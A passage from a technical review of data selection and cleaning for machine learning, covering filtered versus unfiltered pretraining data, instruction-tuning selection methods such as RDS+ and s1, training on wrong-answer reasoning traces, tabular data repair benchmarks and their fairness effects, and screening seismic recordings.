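| Jha and colleagues | 80 million | 32 | 0.6 | 50 | Unfiltered |
| Mohri and colleagues, RefinedWeb filter | 1 billion | 8 | 0.09 | 77 | Unfiltered |

The amount of distinct filtered text per parameter separates the two outcomes. The number of passes alone is not enough, since eight passes were too many for one model and ten were fine for another. Four experiments are too few to set a threshold, and $z$ doesn't account for how much better the filtered text is, so it is only a rough guide.

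The studies also hold different things constant. Goyal and colleagues compared datasets at equal compute, for several compute budgets, which suits a team that knows its budget. Fang and colleagues fixed the budget at one pass over the larger set. The image experiment agrees with their result, because its filtered set was also ahead when it got ten passes and the larger set got one. Mohri and colleagues fixed only the pool and used the best model size and training length for each dataset. Filtering did better when compute allowed one pass over the pool with a model of ordinary size, and the unfiltered pool did better when the model was very large for the amount of text available.

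### What could move the crossing point

Filtered sets might keep their advantage for longer with better training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. The loss eventually rose with more epochs or parameters unless they used stronger regularisation, which kept it falling as the models grew. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, for 600 million or more. Mohri and colleagues tried only values between 0.1 and 0.5, on filtered sets of 14 million to 338 million tokens. Stronger weight decay would probably have helped the pool too, but the filtered sets were repeated more and so had more to gain. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, and they estimate that their full recipe needs about a fifth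 of the data to match the standard one.

Noise can also act as a regulariser, which may be why a small dose of random strings helped. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports that a model with 134 million parameters, trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, reached its lowest validation loss after about five epochs. By epoch 32, the loss had risen by 2.8 nats. When random tokens replaced some of the real ones in training, the loss rose by 1.6 nats and its minimum was slightly lower. Each figure comes from one run. If junk text helps mainly in this way, a team could get the same benefit by adding noise to a filtered set.

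At full scale, a filter could gain an advantage by removing duplicates. A sample of 670 million tokens takes about one token in 360,000 from Common Crawl, so a notice with 1,000 copies on the web would almost never appear in it twice. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and do not expect it to change their general conclusions. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that. They kept 90% of the training tokens unique and filled the other 10% with repeated documents. Repeating a tiny set many times or a large set a few times generally did less harm than intermediate amounts of repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was somewhere above 100 repeats, and it left the model no better than one trained on unique text with two thirds of the compute. Removing duplicates may therefore be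 worthwhile even at budgets where filtering by quality score is not.

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, repeating the training data began to harm these models at four repeats, compared with about eight for dense models with the same number of active parameters. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model would exhaust a strictly filtered set sooner, which favours looser filters. Strong dropout, which switches off random units during training, removed much of the difference between the two kinds of model.

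The choice of test can also move the crossing point. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict classifier-based filtering raised exam accuracy but worsened the loss on most of the reference text. Comparing models by loss therefore tends to favour the unfiltered pool at a smaller training budget than comparing them by exam accuracy does. The pool in these experiments dates from before 2023 and contains little machine-written text, and Mohri and colleagues leave open whether the growing share of such text on the web will harm models that train on all of it.

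## Selecting data for fine-tuning language models

A language model pretrained on web text can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests, so developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token. In instruction tuning, the prompt might be "Summarise this email in one sentence" and the response a good summary. In examples that teach reasoning, the prompt might be a maths problem and the response a reasoning trace, which is a worked solution that can run to thousands of tokens before the final answer. A stronger model often writes the traces, and training a weaker model on them is called distillation.

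Fine-tuning sets range from under a thousand examples to a few million, so teams have to discard data for lack of compute less often than in pretraining. The model already has much of the knowledge the examples draw on, and a small random subset often improves it almost as much as the whole pool does, as in the experiment from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* described at the start.

### Quality and difficulty scores in 2024

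Interest in selection grew after 2023, when Zhou and colleagues reported in *LIMA* that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples could produce a model that people preferred to models fine-tuned on noisier sets ten times as large. Many automatic methods followed. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested four of them:

- Alpagasus has GPT-3.5 rate each instruction–answer pair from 1 to 5 and keeps the highest-rated pairs.
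- Longest keeps the pairs with the longest answers.
- Cherry computes an instruction-following difficulty score, or IFD, which is the model's loss on the answer given the instruction, divided by its loss on the answer alone. A high score means that seeing the instruction hardly helps the model predict the answer.
- DEITA trains a small model to score the pairs, then adds pairs one by one and checks how similar each is to those it has already chosen.

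Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on subsets of four instruction datasets in more than 60 configurations. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the same number of random examples. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and only on this test. It is the only one of the four selection methods that checks for variety in the final set.

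The rankings also changed with the size of the subset and the benchmark. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 pairs written by Databricks employees, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on the average of seven tasks. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two answers follows an instruction, the full dataset beat every subset, selected or random.

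Selection could also cost more than it saved. Fine-tuning on all 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset cost $15.60 in rented computing time. Scoring them cost $34 with DEITA and $111 with Cherry, not including the cost of training on the chosen subset.

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the methods work on pools as large as those developers use. Most of the original tests had used pools of 10,000 to 300,000 examples from a single source. Xia and colleagues used one pool of over a million examples from 16 sources and another of about 440,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. They tried six methods that use the model itself for scoring, and almost none clearly beat random selection. On the mixed pools, methods that aimed for variety did better than methods that aimed for quality. Keeping longer examples helped more reliably, especially with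 a weaker base model such as Llama 3 8B.

### Selecting examples similar to the target

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that many selection methods do worse when the pool is larger, even though a larger pool contains more good examples. They chose 10,000 examples at a time from the unfiltered data behind Tülu 2, an openly documented instruction-tuned model, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set. The table shows the average score over seven tests, which cover knowledge, maths, reasoning, reading, code and chat.

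| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Most similar to the target (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Filtering keeps 5% of the small pool and under 0.2% of the large one. When so little is kept, filtering by a flawed score selects only the most extreme examples, which are often extreme because they are odd. Gao described the same problem for web filters.

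RDS+ scores examples by how much they resemble the task, and does not judge their quality. It needs a few dozen to a few hundred query examples of the kind of task that the model should do well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every example in the pool, and every query example, through the model that is about to be fine-tuned.
2. Average the numbers in the model's last hidden layer over all tokens, with weights that depend on each token's position. This gives one vector per example.
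3. Compute the cosine of the angle between each pool vector and each query vector. A cosine near 1 means that the model represents the two examples in a similar way.
4. Let the queries take turns. Each adds the pool example most similar to it that it has not yet picked, until the set is full.

With 100 queries and a budget of 10,000 examples, each query contributes 100. Selecting examples for each query in turn stops a few queries with many close matches from filling the whole set, and it worked best in pilot experiments.

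Ivison and colleagues built one dataset for all seven tests by choosing examples for each test in turn until they had 326,000, about 6% of the pool. RDS+ scored 50.9, against 47.5 for a random set balanced across sources and 44.5 for a plain random subset. Training on the entire pool scored 50.8, about the same as RDS+, but RDS+ did better than the full pool when it selected more than a million examples. Every run lasted two epochs, so the full-pool model received about 18 times as many updates as the one trained on 326,000 examples.

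Half of RDS+'s advantage over plain random selection comes from balancing the sources. The pool consists mostly of two large collections, so a plain random subset does too. More than half of RDS+'s average gain over balanced random selection comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, on which RDS+ scored 35.2 and balanced selection 21.8. On MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, RDS+ did slightly worse.

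Processing a token without training on it takes about a third of the compute of training on it. Scoring the whole pool therefore takes about three times as much compute as training for two epochs on 6% of it, assuming examples of average length. Scoring and training together use enough compute to train on about 1.3 million random examples instead. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ made up for its extra compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more.

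The main reason for caution is that the query examples came from the tests' development sets or accompanying sample questions, so RDS+ selected training data similar to the test. This is reasonable when building a model for a known use, but it does not show that the chosen examples are better in general. Ivison and colleagues also tried queries from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests unrelated to most of the tests. On the Tülu 2 pool, these queries gave 50.4, almost as good as before. On the newer Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 chosen examples, they gave 67.3, well below the 74.7 of balanced random selection. The chat score rose from 72.4 to 84.5, while scores on two reading tests fell by about 20 points. With queries from the tests, RDS+ scored 76.1 on this pool. Each RDS+ figure comes from a single run.

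Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, measure usefulness to the target more directly. Suppose that one small training step on a pool example $x$ changes the model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta_x$. The loss on a target example $z$ then falls by approximately

$$\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_x,z)\approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta,z),\,\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\big\rangle$$

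where $\eta$ is the step size. The right-hand side stays the same if $x$ and $z$ change places. A step on $x$ therefore helps $z$ about as much as a step on $z$ helps $x$. Instead of training on each of 30,000 pool examples to see which ones help the target, Jain and colleagues train briefly on the target examples and see which pool examples change most.

They used 1,024 target examples to select up to 8,192 from a pool of about 37,000, taking half of the set by score and half at random. Every run had the same number of updates, they tuned the learning rate for random selection, and they averaged over ten runs. The selected sets gave a lower loss on the target than random sets, in some cases as low as a random set twice the size would give. The gain was small when the whole pool came from the target source, where every example is already relevant. In instruction tuning, picking the examples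 whose answers the model was most uncertain about did no better than random selection, although a similar rule had worked for Kolossov and colleagues on the car images.

A developer with 1,024 target examples could also train on them. Neither the selected nor the random sets in this experiment contained those examples, so the results do not show whether selection adds anything beyond training on them.

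### Coverage as an explanation for the strength of random subsets

Most developers want a model that does many things, so they have no single target when selecting data. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five difficulty scores for this situation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best, though some scores did well on particular datasets. In most cases, accuracy stopped rising by the time they used half of the data.

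Pandia and colleagues attribute this to coverage, as Zheng and colleagues did for images, but they measure it differently. They turn each example into a vector, group the vectors into clusters, and compare the share of each cluster in the pool, $P$, with its share in the subset, $Q$. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

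where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for web filters. If the pool is half maths and half chat, a subset with 60% maths has a divergence of 0.005, and a subset with only maths has 0.216. Random subsets had the lowest divergence in every setting. The rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ran from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that resembled the pool more closely gave better models.

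However, these correlations combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the pool resembles the pool more than a subset with 1% does, but it also contains 75 times as much data. Accuracy and coverage would therefore rise together even if coverage had no effect of its own. Pandia and colleagues leave causation to future work.

They also tested a method that selects for coverage. It makes as many clusters as there are examples to choose, then takes one example at random from each. On the three question sets it did about as well as random selection, as expected where a random subset already covers the pool. They then tried 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data, which mixes many subjects and tasks. The table shows OLMo's scores on BBH and on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions.

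| Selection method | BBH, 1% kept | BBH, 10% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 5% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.4 | 48.5 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Highest loss | 11.5 | 48.7 | 6.5 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| One per cluster | 48.6 | 49.6 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| Whole pool | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Fine-tuning on the 500 examples with the highest loss gave very poor scores on both tests, while 500 random examples matched the other methods. Across three tests and five retention rates, choosing one example per cluster beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because random selection scored 36.5 on HumanEval with 5% of the data and 31.1 with 10%.

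Taking one example per cluster makes rare kinds of example more common than they are in the pool, because a cluster of 300 similar chat requests and a cluster of three unusual ones each contribute one example. The method therefore resembles the source balancing that helped Ivison and colleagues, and it is most likely to help where a few large sources dominate.

### Random variation between runs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how large a gain from data selection must be to be detectable. The study scored reasoning traces on whether they show thinking in progress, weighting signs of backtracking at 0.40, signs of checking at 0.25, flowing prose at 0.25 and length at 0.10. The 15,607 highest-scoring rows averaged 0.836, against 0.587 for a random set of the same size. The researchers had registered a prediction that selection would beat the random set by more than two points, but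 it did so by only half a point.

They also trained one configuration three times and changed only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4.4 points. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ points reliably, a team needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{3.24\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each kind. This gives 100 runs to detect two points and about 1,600 to detect half a point. The experiment therefore rules out a very large benefit from this score, but not a small one. Three runs determine $\sigma$ only roughly, and another model or test could vary much less.

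### LIMO and s1

Two sets of reasoning traces from 2025 became the best-known evidence that a small number of good examples can be enough for fine-tuning. LIMO has 817 maths problems with carefully selected solutions, and s1 has 1,000 questions, mostly on maths and science. Both teams fine-tuned instruction-tuned models with 32 billion parameters.

Ye and colleagues reported that their model, trained on LIMO, solved 57.1% of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, and 94.8% of MATH500, a set of 500 other competition problems. A model trained on 100,000 random examples from NuminaMath, a large public collection, solved 6.5% and 59.2%. This gap does not isolate the effect of selection, because the two training sets come from different pools and differ in their problems, who wrote the solutions and how long the solutions are.

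Length and style alone could account for much of the gap. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared short solutions sampled from NuminaMath, averaging 426 tokens, with traces from a model in its "thinking" mode, averaging 9,062. The long traces contain many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark changes of approach. Models trained with the standard loss did better the longer and more complex the traces were. Measuring the effect of LIMO's selection would require a comparison against 817 random problems from its candidate pool, with solutions in the same style.

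Muennighoff and colleagues ran that kind of control for s1. They collected about 59,000 questions and used one of Google's Gemini models to write a reasoning trace for each. They dropped questions that either of two smaller models could answer, then sampled 1,000 examples across subjects, favouring long traces. They compared these with other sets from the same pool. The table shows accuracy in percent on AIME 2024 (30 problems), MATH500 and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

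| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1's 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The s1 selection beat the random set on all three tests, which is the fairest evidence that its selection helped. However, its lead on AIME was four problems out of 30. On that test, selecting for length alone or variety alone did no better than random selection, and only combining them did. Training on the full pool gave about the same performance on every test but took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven, so the benefit of selection was the compute it saved.

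Whether these 1,000 examples help also depends on the model. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used the updated version of the s1 set to fine-tune four models that could already reason at length. Three of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the new traces. Their average scores over five maths tests rose from 40.7 to 43.4, from 48.3 to 51.8 and from 51.6 to 57.2. The average score of the fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, fell from 59.3 to 51.4. A small set can teach a model a way of working that it lacks, but it may also overwrite a better one that the model already has.

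### Keeping only traces with correct answers

The s1 team reported that only a little over half of its 1,000 traces reached the right answer. Most teams would have removed the others. The usual method, rejection sampling, is to have a strong model solve each problem several times and discard the traces whose final answer doesn't match the known one.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models on the discarded traces alone. Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the researchers sorted them by whether the answer was right. The table shows the best test accuracy, in percent, that the much smaller Gemma-2-2B reached during training. In Countdown, the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The dataset has no human solutions.

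| Task | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Correct-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning on wrong-answer traces worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. The wrong-answer traces trailed by a few points on MATH and MBPP, and by 20 points on Countdown. Two other models showed a similar gap on Countdown, scoring 21% and 18% with wrong-answer traces against 38% and 34% with correct ones.

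Human solutions did worst on the three tasks that have them, even though they are all correct. A filter for verified correctness alone would therefore have chosen the worst set on those tasks. Chandra and colleagues think that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output. When the large Gemma model paraphrased the human solutions to MATH without adding anything, the small model's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%.

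Yu and colleagues ran a larger version of the comparison. Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Models trained only on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones, and kept 94.7% of the improvement over the untrained model. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two kinds of model differed by about one point on average.

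Whether filtering helps may depend on how hard the problems are. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Klear-Reasoner* that unfiltered traces hurt their model when the problems were easy but not when they were hard, where the wrong traces may even have helped. They kept every response in their 1.5 million maths and coding training examples because most of the problems counted as difficult. Filtering also helped in two other projects from 2025, NaturalReasoning, a large collection of reasoning questions, and Co-PatcheR, which trains small models to repair software.

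### Why a wrong answer differs from a wrong class label

A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" has one training target, which is wrong, whereas a trace has a target for every token. The average trace in Yu and colleagues' data had 1,337 tokens, only a few of which gave the final answer. The rest can include a sensible plan, correct algebra and useful checks, along with a single mistake.

A mistake in a trace need not make the later steps useless for training, because the model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Suppose a trace contains "7 × 8 = 54, and 54 + 6 = 60". The multiplication is wrong, but the addition is correct, so it is still a good example of adding.

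Yu and colleagues tested their models on the problems whose wrong solutions they had used for training. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them before training, 34.6% after training on the wrong traces and 36.4% after training on the correct ones. Its accuracy would have fallen if it had memorised the wrong answers. The small transformer described earlier, which trained on bare sums with no steps, did learn to reproduce its wrong answers, but it also trained for much longer. Yu and colleagues stopped after three epochs and often had several different wrong traces for a problem, so their result may partly reflect early stopping and the difficulty of memorising contradictory answers.

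The final answer is also a poor measure of the reasoning. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, the large Gemma model had to count the four-course programmes a student could choose under certain rules. It counted some cases twice and described others wrongly, but its total of nine happened to be right, so the trace passed the filter. The researchers also read ten correct-answer and ten wrong-answer traces by hand. Four of the correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed and six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, so by this rough count the filter had not separated good reasoning from bad.

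Some kinds of error do reduce accuracy, however. Chandra and colleagues had the large model write flawed solutions with invented formulas and mixed them with correct-answer traces. As the flawed share rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The model scored 12% before fine-tuning, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse.

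This probably explains the result on Countdown. The researchers kept only wrong traces that used the given numbers according to the rules, so those traces failed at the goal of the task, reaching the target. Such a trace works more like a wrong class label. Software repair may be similar, since a patch that leaves the bug in place fails at its purpose.

### What else changes when wrong traces go

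Removing wrong traces also shifts the training data towards easier problems. Suppose a strong model attempts 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard problems 16 times each, and gets 90% of the easy attempts and 20% of the hard ones right. The filter keeps 14,400 easy traces and 3,200 hard ones, so the share of traces from hard problems falls from 50% to 18%. The benefit of cleaner traces has to outweigh this loss for the filter to improve performance on hard problems, which may be one reason it did not do so for Su and colleagues.

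The same effect complicates comparisons between correct and wrong traces. Chandra and colleagues had only 594 wrong-answer traces on GSM8K, which they compared with 594 random correct ones. The wrong traces came from problems that the large Gemma model got wrong at least once. These problems were harder on average, which may have helped the model trained on the wrong traces.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of problems matters. Yu and colleagues trained models on correct traces from either 500 problems with 128 attempts each or 16,000 problems with four attempts each, and the models did equally well. They also trained models only on problems that the models could already solve, 444 for one and 643 for another, and matched the results from 3,000 random problems. These findings seem to contradict the case for coverage, but all of the problems are maths questions that call for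 similar habits of reasoning, whereas the Tülu 3 mixture contains different kinds of task. Covering many kinds of task may matter more than covering many problems of one kind.

Set size is another confound. Yu and colleagues had 16% more wrong traces than correct ones, which slightly favours the wrong traces. In one comparison, *Hint Tuning* uses 1,000 traces against 421, so the result reflects the amount of data as well as its quality. Chandra and colleagues used sets of equal size in most of their other tasks, which makes their Countdown result the cleanest evidence that correct answers matter.

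In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues did not train on the whole mixed pool or on a random subset of equal size. A random mixture would probably score between the wrong-only and correct-only sets, so the filter's advantage over it is unlikely to exceed 2% of the accuracy.

A separate experiment with few correct traces came closer to a comparison with the whole pool. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters for 15 epochs on 512 correct traces gave an average accuracy of 20.4% on five maths tests. Adding 2,560 wrong traces raised it to 26.4%, although the larger set also received six times as many updates. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew towards 5,120. Discarding wrong traces therefore reduces accuracy most when correct ones are scarce, which is often the case for the hardest problems.

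## Cleaning tables and scientific measurements

Like a reasoning trace, a row in a table can be partly wrong. A customer's record may have a mistyped income and nineteen correct entries. Deleting the row also loses the nineteen correct entries, so people who work with tables usually repair the wrong cell instead. Repairs keep the number of rows the same, so a model trained on the repaired table can be compared directly with one trained on the original. When cleaning deletes rows, the comparison needs a random subset of equal size.

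### Five kinds of error and their repairs

Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning*, reviewed 101 papers on detecting and repairing data errors. Five kinds of error account for most of the experiments on tables:

- **Missing values** are empty cells. They are easy to find unless somebody typed a placeholder, such as 999999 for a phone number. The options are to delete the row or to fill the cell (imputation) with the column's mean, median or most frequent value, with a separate category called "missing", or with a prediction from the other columns.
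- **Outliers** are values far from the rest of their column. One rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Another takes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles and flags anything more than 1.5 times that range beyond either end. The usual repair replaces the value with the column's mean or median.
- **Duplicates** are rows that describe the same thing. The repair keeps one and deletes the others.
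- **Inconsistencies** are different spellings of the same entry, such as "CA" and "California". The repair changes them all to the most common spelling.
- **Wrong labels** need a detector such as confident learning, which then supplies a new label.

Every repair except merging spellings involves a guess about the true value or about which rows match. Suppose a quarter of a shop's customers are under 28 and a quarter are over 48. The percentile rule flags every age above 48 + 1.5 × 20 = 78. If a customer really is 80, replacing that age with the mean turns a correct value into an error.

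### CleanML's test of whether cleaning helped

Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *CleanML*, collected 14 real datasets and trained seven standard classifiers on them, from logistic regression to boosted decision trees. For each combination of dataset, error type, cleaning method and classifier, they did the following:

1. Split the table at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. Clean both parts, using means and other statistics from the training part only.
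3. Train one model on the original training part and one on the cleaned part, tuning both.
4. Score both models on the cleaned test part.
5. Repeat this for 20 random splits, and use paired t-tests to decide whether cleaning had a positive, negative or insignificant effect.

On a set of EEG (brain-wave) readings, for example, replacing outliers with the mean raised logistic regression's accuracy from 63.4% to 66.8% in one split, and the gain was clearly significant over all 20 splits.

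Li and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests, since some of the thousands they ran would look significant by chance. But a t-test treats the 20 splits as independent even though they reuse the same rows, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

| Error type | Comparison | Tests | Positive | Insignificant | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Filling cells against deleting rows | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
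| Wrong labels | Correcting against leaving | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | Replacing against leaving | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistencies | Merging against leaving | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | Deleting against leaving | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Filling in missing values worked better than deleting the incomplete rows about twice as often as it worked worse. Removing duplicates hurt twice as often as it helped, because the detectors also flagged rows that only looked alike, and deleting those lost real examples.

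The effect of cleaning depended more on the dataset than on the classifier. Filling in missing values helped in 86% of the tests on US census data but made no significant difference in 88% of those on Airbnb listings. The main exception was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which improved with outlier cleaning in 52% of tests. It predicts from distances between rows, and one extreme value can dominate a distance.

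HoloClean, a complex system that infers likely values from the whole table, did no better than filling in a mean or median. Comparisons between repair methods deserve caution, though. While reusing Li and colleagues' code for *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2024), Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues found a bug that sometimes attached scores to the wrong cleaning method. Li and colleagues have since fixed it.

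### Cleaning the test data too

The 47% figure for wrong labels combines two experiments. In one, Li and colleagues corrected the training labels and compared the resulting model with one trained on the uncorrected labels. Cleaning helped in 19% of these tests and hurt in 22%. In the other, they kept the model fixed and compared its scores before and after correcting the test labels. Scores rose in 75% of tests and fell in 8%.

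The second result does not show a better model, because the model's predictions are the same either way. A higher score is not necessarily more accurate either. Confident learning changes labels that contradict a model's predictions, so the corrected test labels tend to agree with the predictions of similar models.

The training result also comes mostly from artificial errors, since the team flipped 5% of the labels in four of the five datasets. The fifth, Clothing, had real label errors. On that dataset, automatic correction had a negative effect in 9 of 14 tests, and correction by people gave better models than the best automatic method.

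Cleaning a test set's input columns is different from correcting its labels, because a company can clean the inputs of each new record before its model makes a prediction but cannot correct the label of a record whose outcome is still unknown. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* reports that, with the same cleaned training data, changing how the test data are cleaned can change which type of regression model does best, so the choice of model can depend on how incoming data will be cleaned.

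### Later benchmarks

CleanML's real datasets had no verified correct version. Abdelaal, Hammacher and Schöning (2023) chose 14 datasets with verified correct versions for *REIN*, so they could check the repairs directly. They tested 19 detection methods and 19 repair methods.

Poor repairs could make models perform much worse. On one regression dataset from NASA, boosted trees had an error of 1.54 when trained on the true values and between 1.78 and 35.9 when trained on the repaired versions. On a dataset of citations with duplicates and wrong labels, most classifiers performed about as well after the flagged rows were deleted as they did with the true data, but filling those rows in with a model's predictions made results much worse.

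False alarms do no harm if every flagged cell is replaced with its true value. One detector wrongly flagged 6,843 cells of a breast cancer dataset, and this perfect repair left those cells unchanged. With ordinary repairs, false alarms corrupt good data. Another detector was among the best at finding errors in a census table, but it also wrongly flagged 118,741 cells and caused problems in most of the versions repaired from its flags.

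Abdelaal and colleagues also found that models trained on dirty or badly repaired data could still predict well when the test data were high quality. Cleaning new records can therefore help even without retraining the model.

*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that no model trained on deliberately corrupted data beat the same model trained on the clean version. That comparison measures the benefit of a perfect repair, which real cleaning methods rarely achieve.

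Language models can also repair tables, but the usual benchmarks may overstate how well. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) compares familiar public tables of hospitals, films and breweries with new real records and with versions that use invented names. On the hospital table, the gap between results on the original and on an invented version widened with model size. The study found no sign that the models had memorised the rows, so they may instead have learned facts about the hospitals. Such facts would not help with a company's private records.

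### Gaps between demographic groups

Deleting incomplete rows reduces the share of groups that have missing values more often. Suppose a table has 800 people from one group and 200 from another, and 5% of the first group and 30% of the second have a missing value. Deletion leaves 760 and 140, so the smaller group's share falls from 20% to under 16%. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that deleting or altering such rows can bias the sample. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes medical data on which different methods of filling in missing values led to very similar overall performance but different accuracy gaps between groups.

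Guha and colleagues trained and evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They compared recall and precision between groups defined by sex, race and age. For loans, recall is the share the model approves among people who would repay, and precision is the share who repay among people the model approves. Cleaning widens a gap if it increases the difference between two groups' recall or precision. The table leaves out insignificant changes.

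| Cleaning | Accuracy better / worse | Recall gap narrower / wider | Precision gap narrower / wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling missing values | 44% / 13% | 15% / 37% | 31% / 22% |
| Replacing outliers | 22% / 48% | 4% / 49% | 15% / 24% |
| Correcting labels | 62% / 24% | 81% / 5% | 33% / 48% |

A model can thus become more accurate overall while rejecting a larger share of the deserving applicants in one group. The baseline for missing values was a model trained without the incomplete rows, so filling in missing values is not always fairer than deleting those rows. The results also depended on how Guha and colleagues defined the groups. When they combined two attributes, such as sex and race, filling in missing values narrowed the recall gap slightly more often than it widened it.

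Some of the harm is avoidable. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, error type and measure, at least one cleaning method did not widen the fairness gap, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. For categorical data, filling in missing values with a separate "missing" category worked best. In the census data, occupation is blank for children because they have none. A "missing" category preserves that information, whereas filling in the most common occupation gives them a false one.

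Outlier cleaning lowered accuracy here more often than it raised it, the reverse of the CleanML result. The type of data probably explains much of the difference. Most of CleanML's gains came from EEG and sensor readings, where an extreme value may be an instrument fault, whereas an extreme income in a census may be correct.

### Screening seismic recordings by clarity

The same problem arises with scientific instruments when the signal is faint. The seismology study by Yu and colleagues, the source of the selection-effect formula, tested screening, which deletes recordings whose signal-to-noise ratio is below a threshold. This ratio compares the strength of the signal with the background in decibels, and each increase of 6 decibels doubles the signal's relative strength.

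One task was phase picking, marking when an earthquake's P and S waves (the faster and slower kinds) reach a station. The pool had 61,429 recordings with arrival times marked by people. The strict screen kept 39,718, and the control was a random set of the same size with the same mix of P and S labels. Yu and colleagues trained three pairs of models from a released network and three from random weights. The table shows the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of the models trained on screened data minus that of the models trained on random data.

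| Training | Unfiltered test | Screened test |
|---|---|---|
| Released network, 2,000 steps | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Released network, 4,000 steps | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Random weights, 10,000 steps | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Random weights, 20,000 steps | −0.002 | +0.009 |

Screening never raised the average on the unfiltered test, but results varied a good deal between pairs. After 10,000 steps from random weights, screening scored 0.017 higher than random selection in one pair and 0.058 lower in another. In a further experiment, with the training length chosen on separate validation earthquakes, the differences on the unfiltered test were −0.003 and −0.010.

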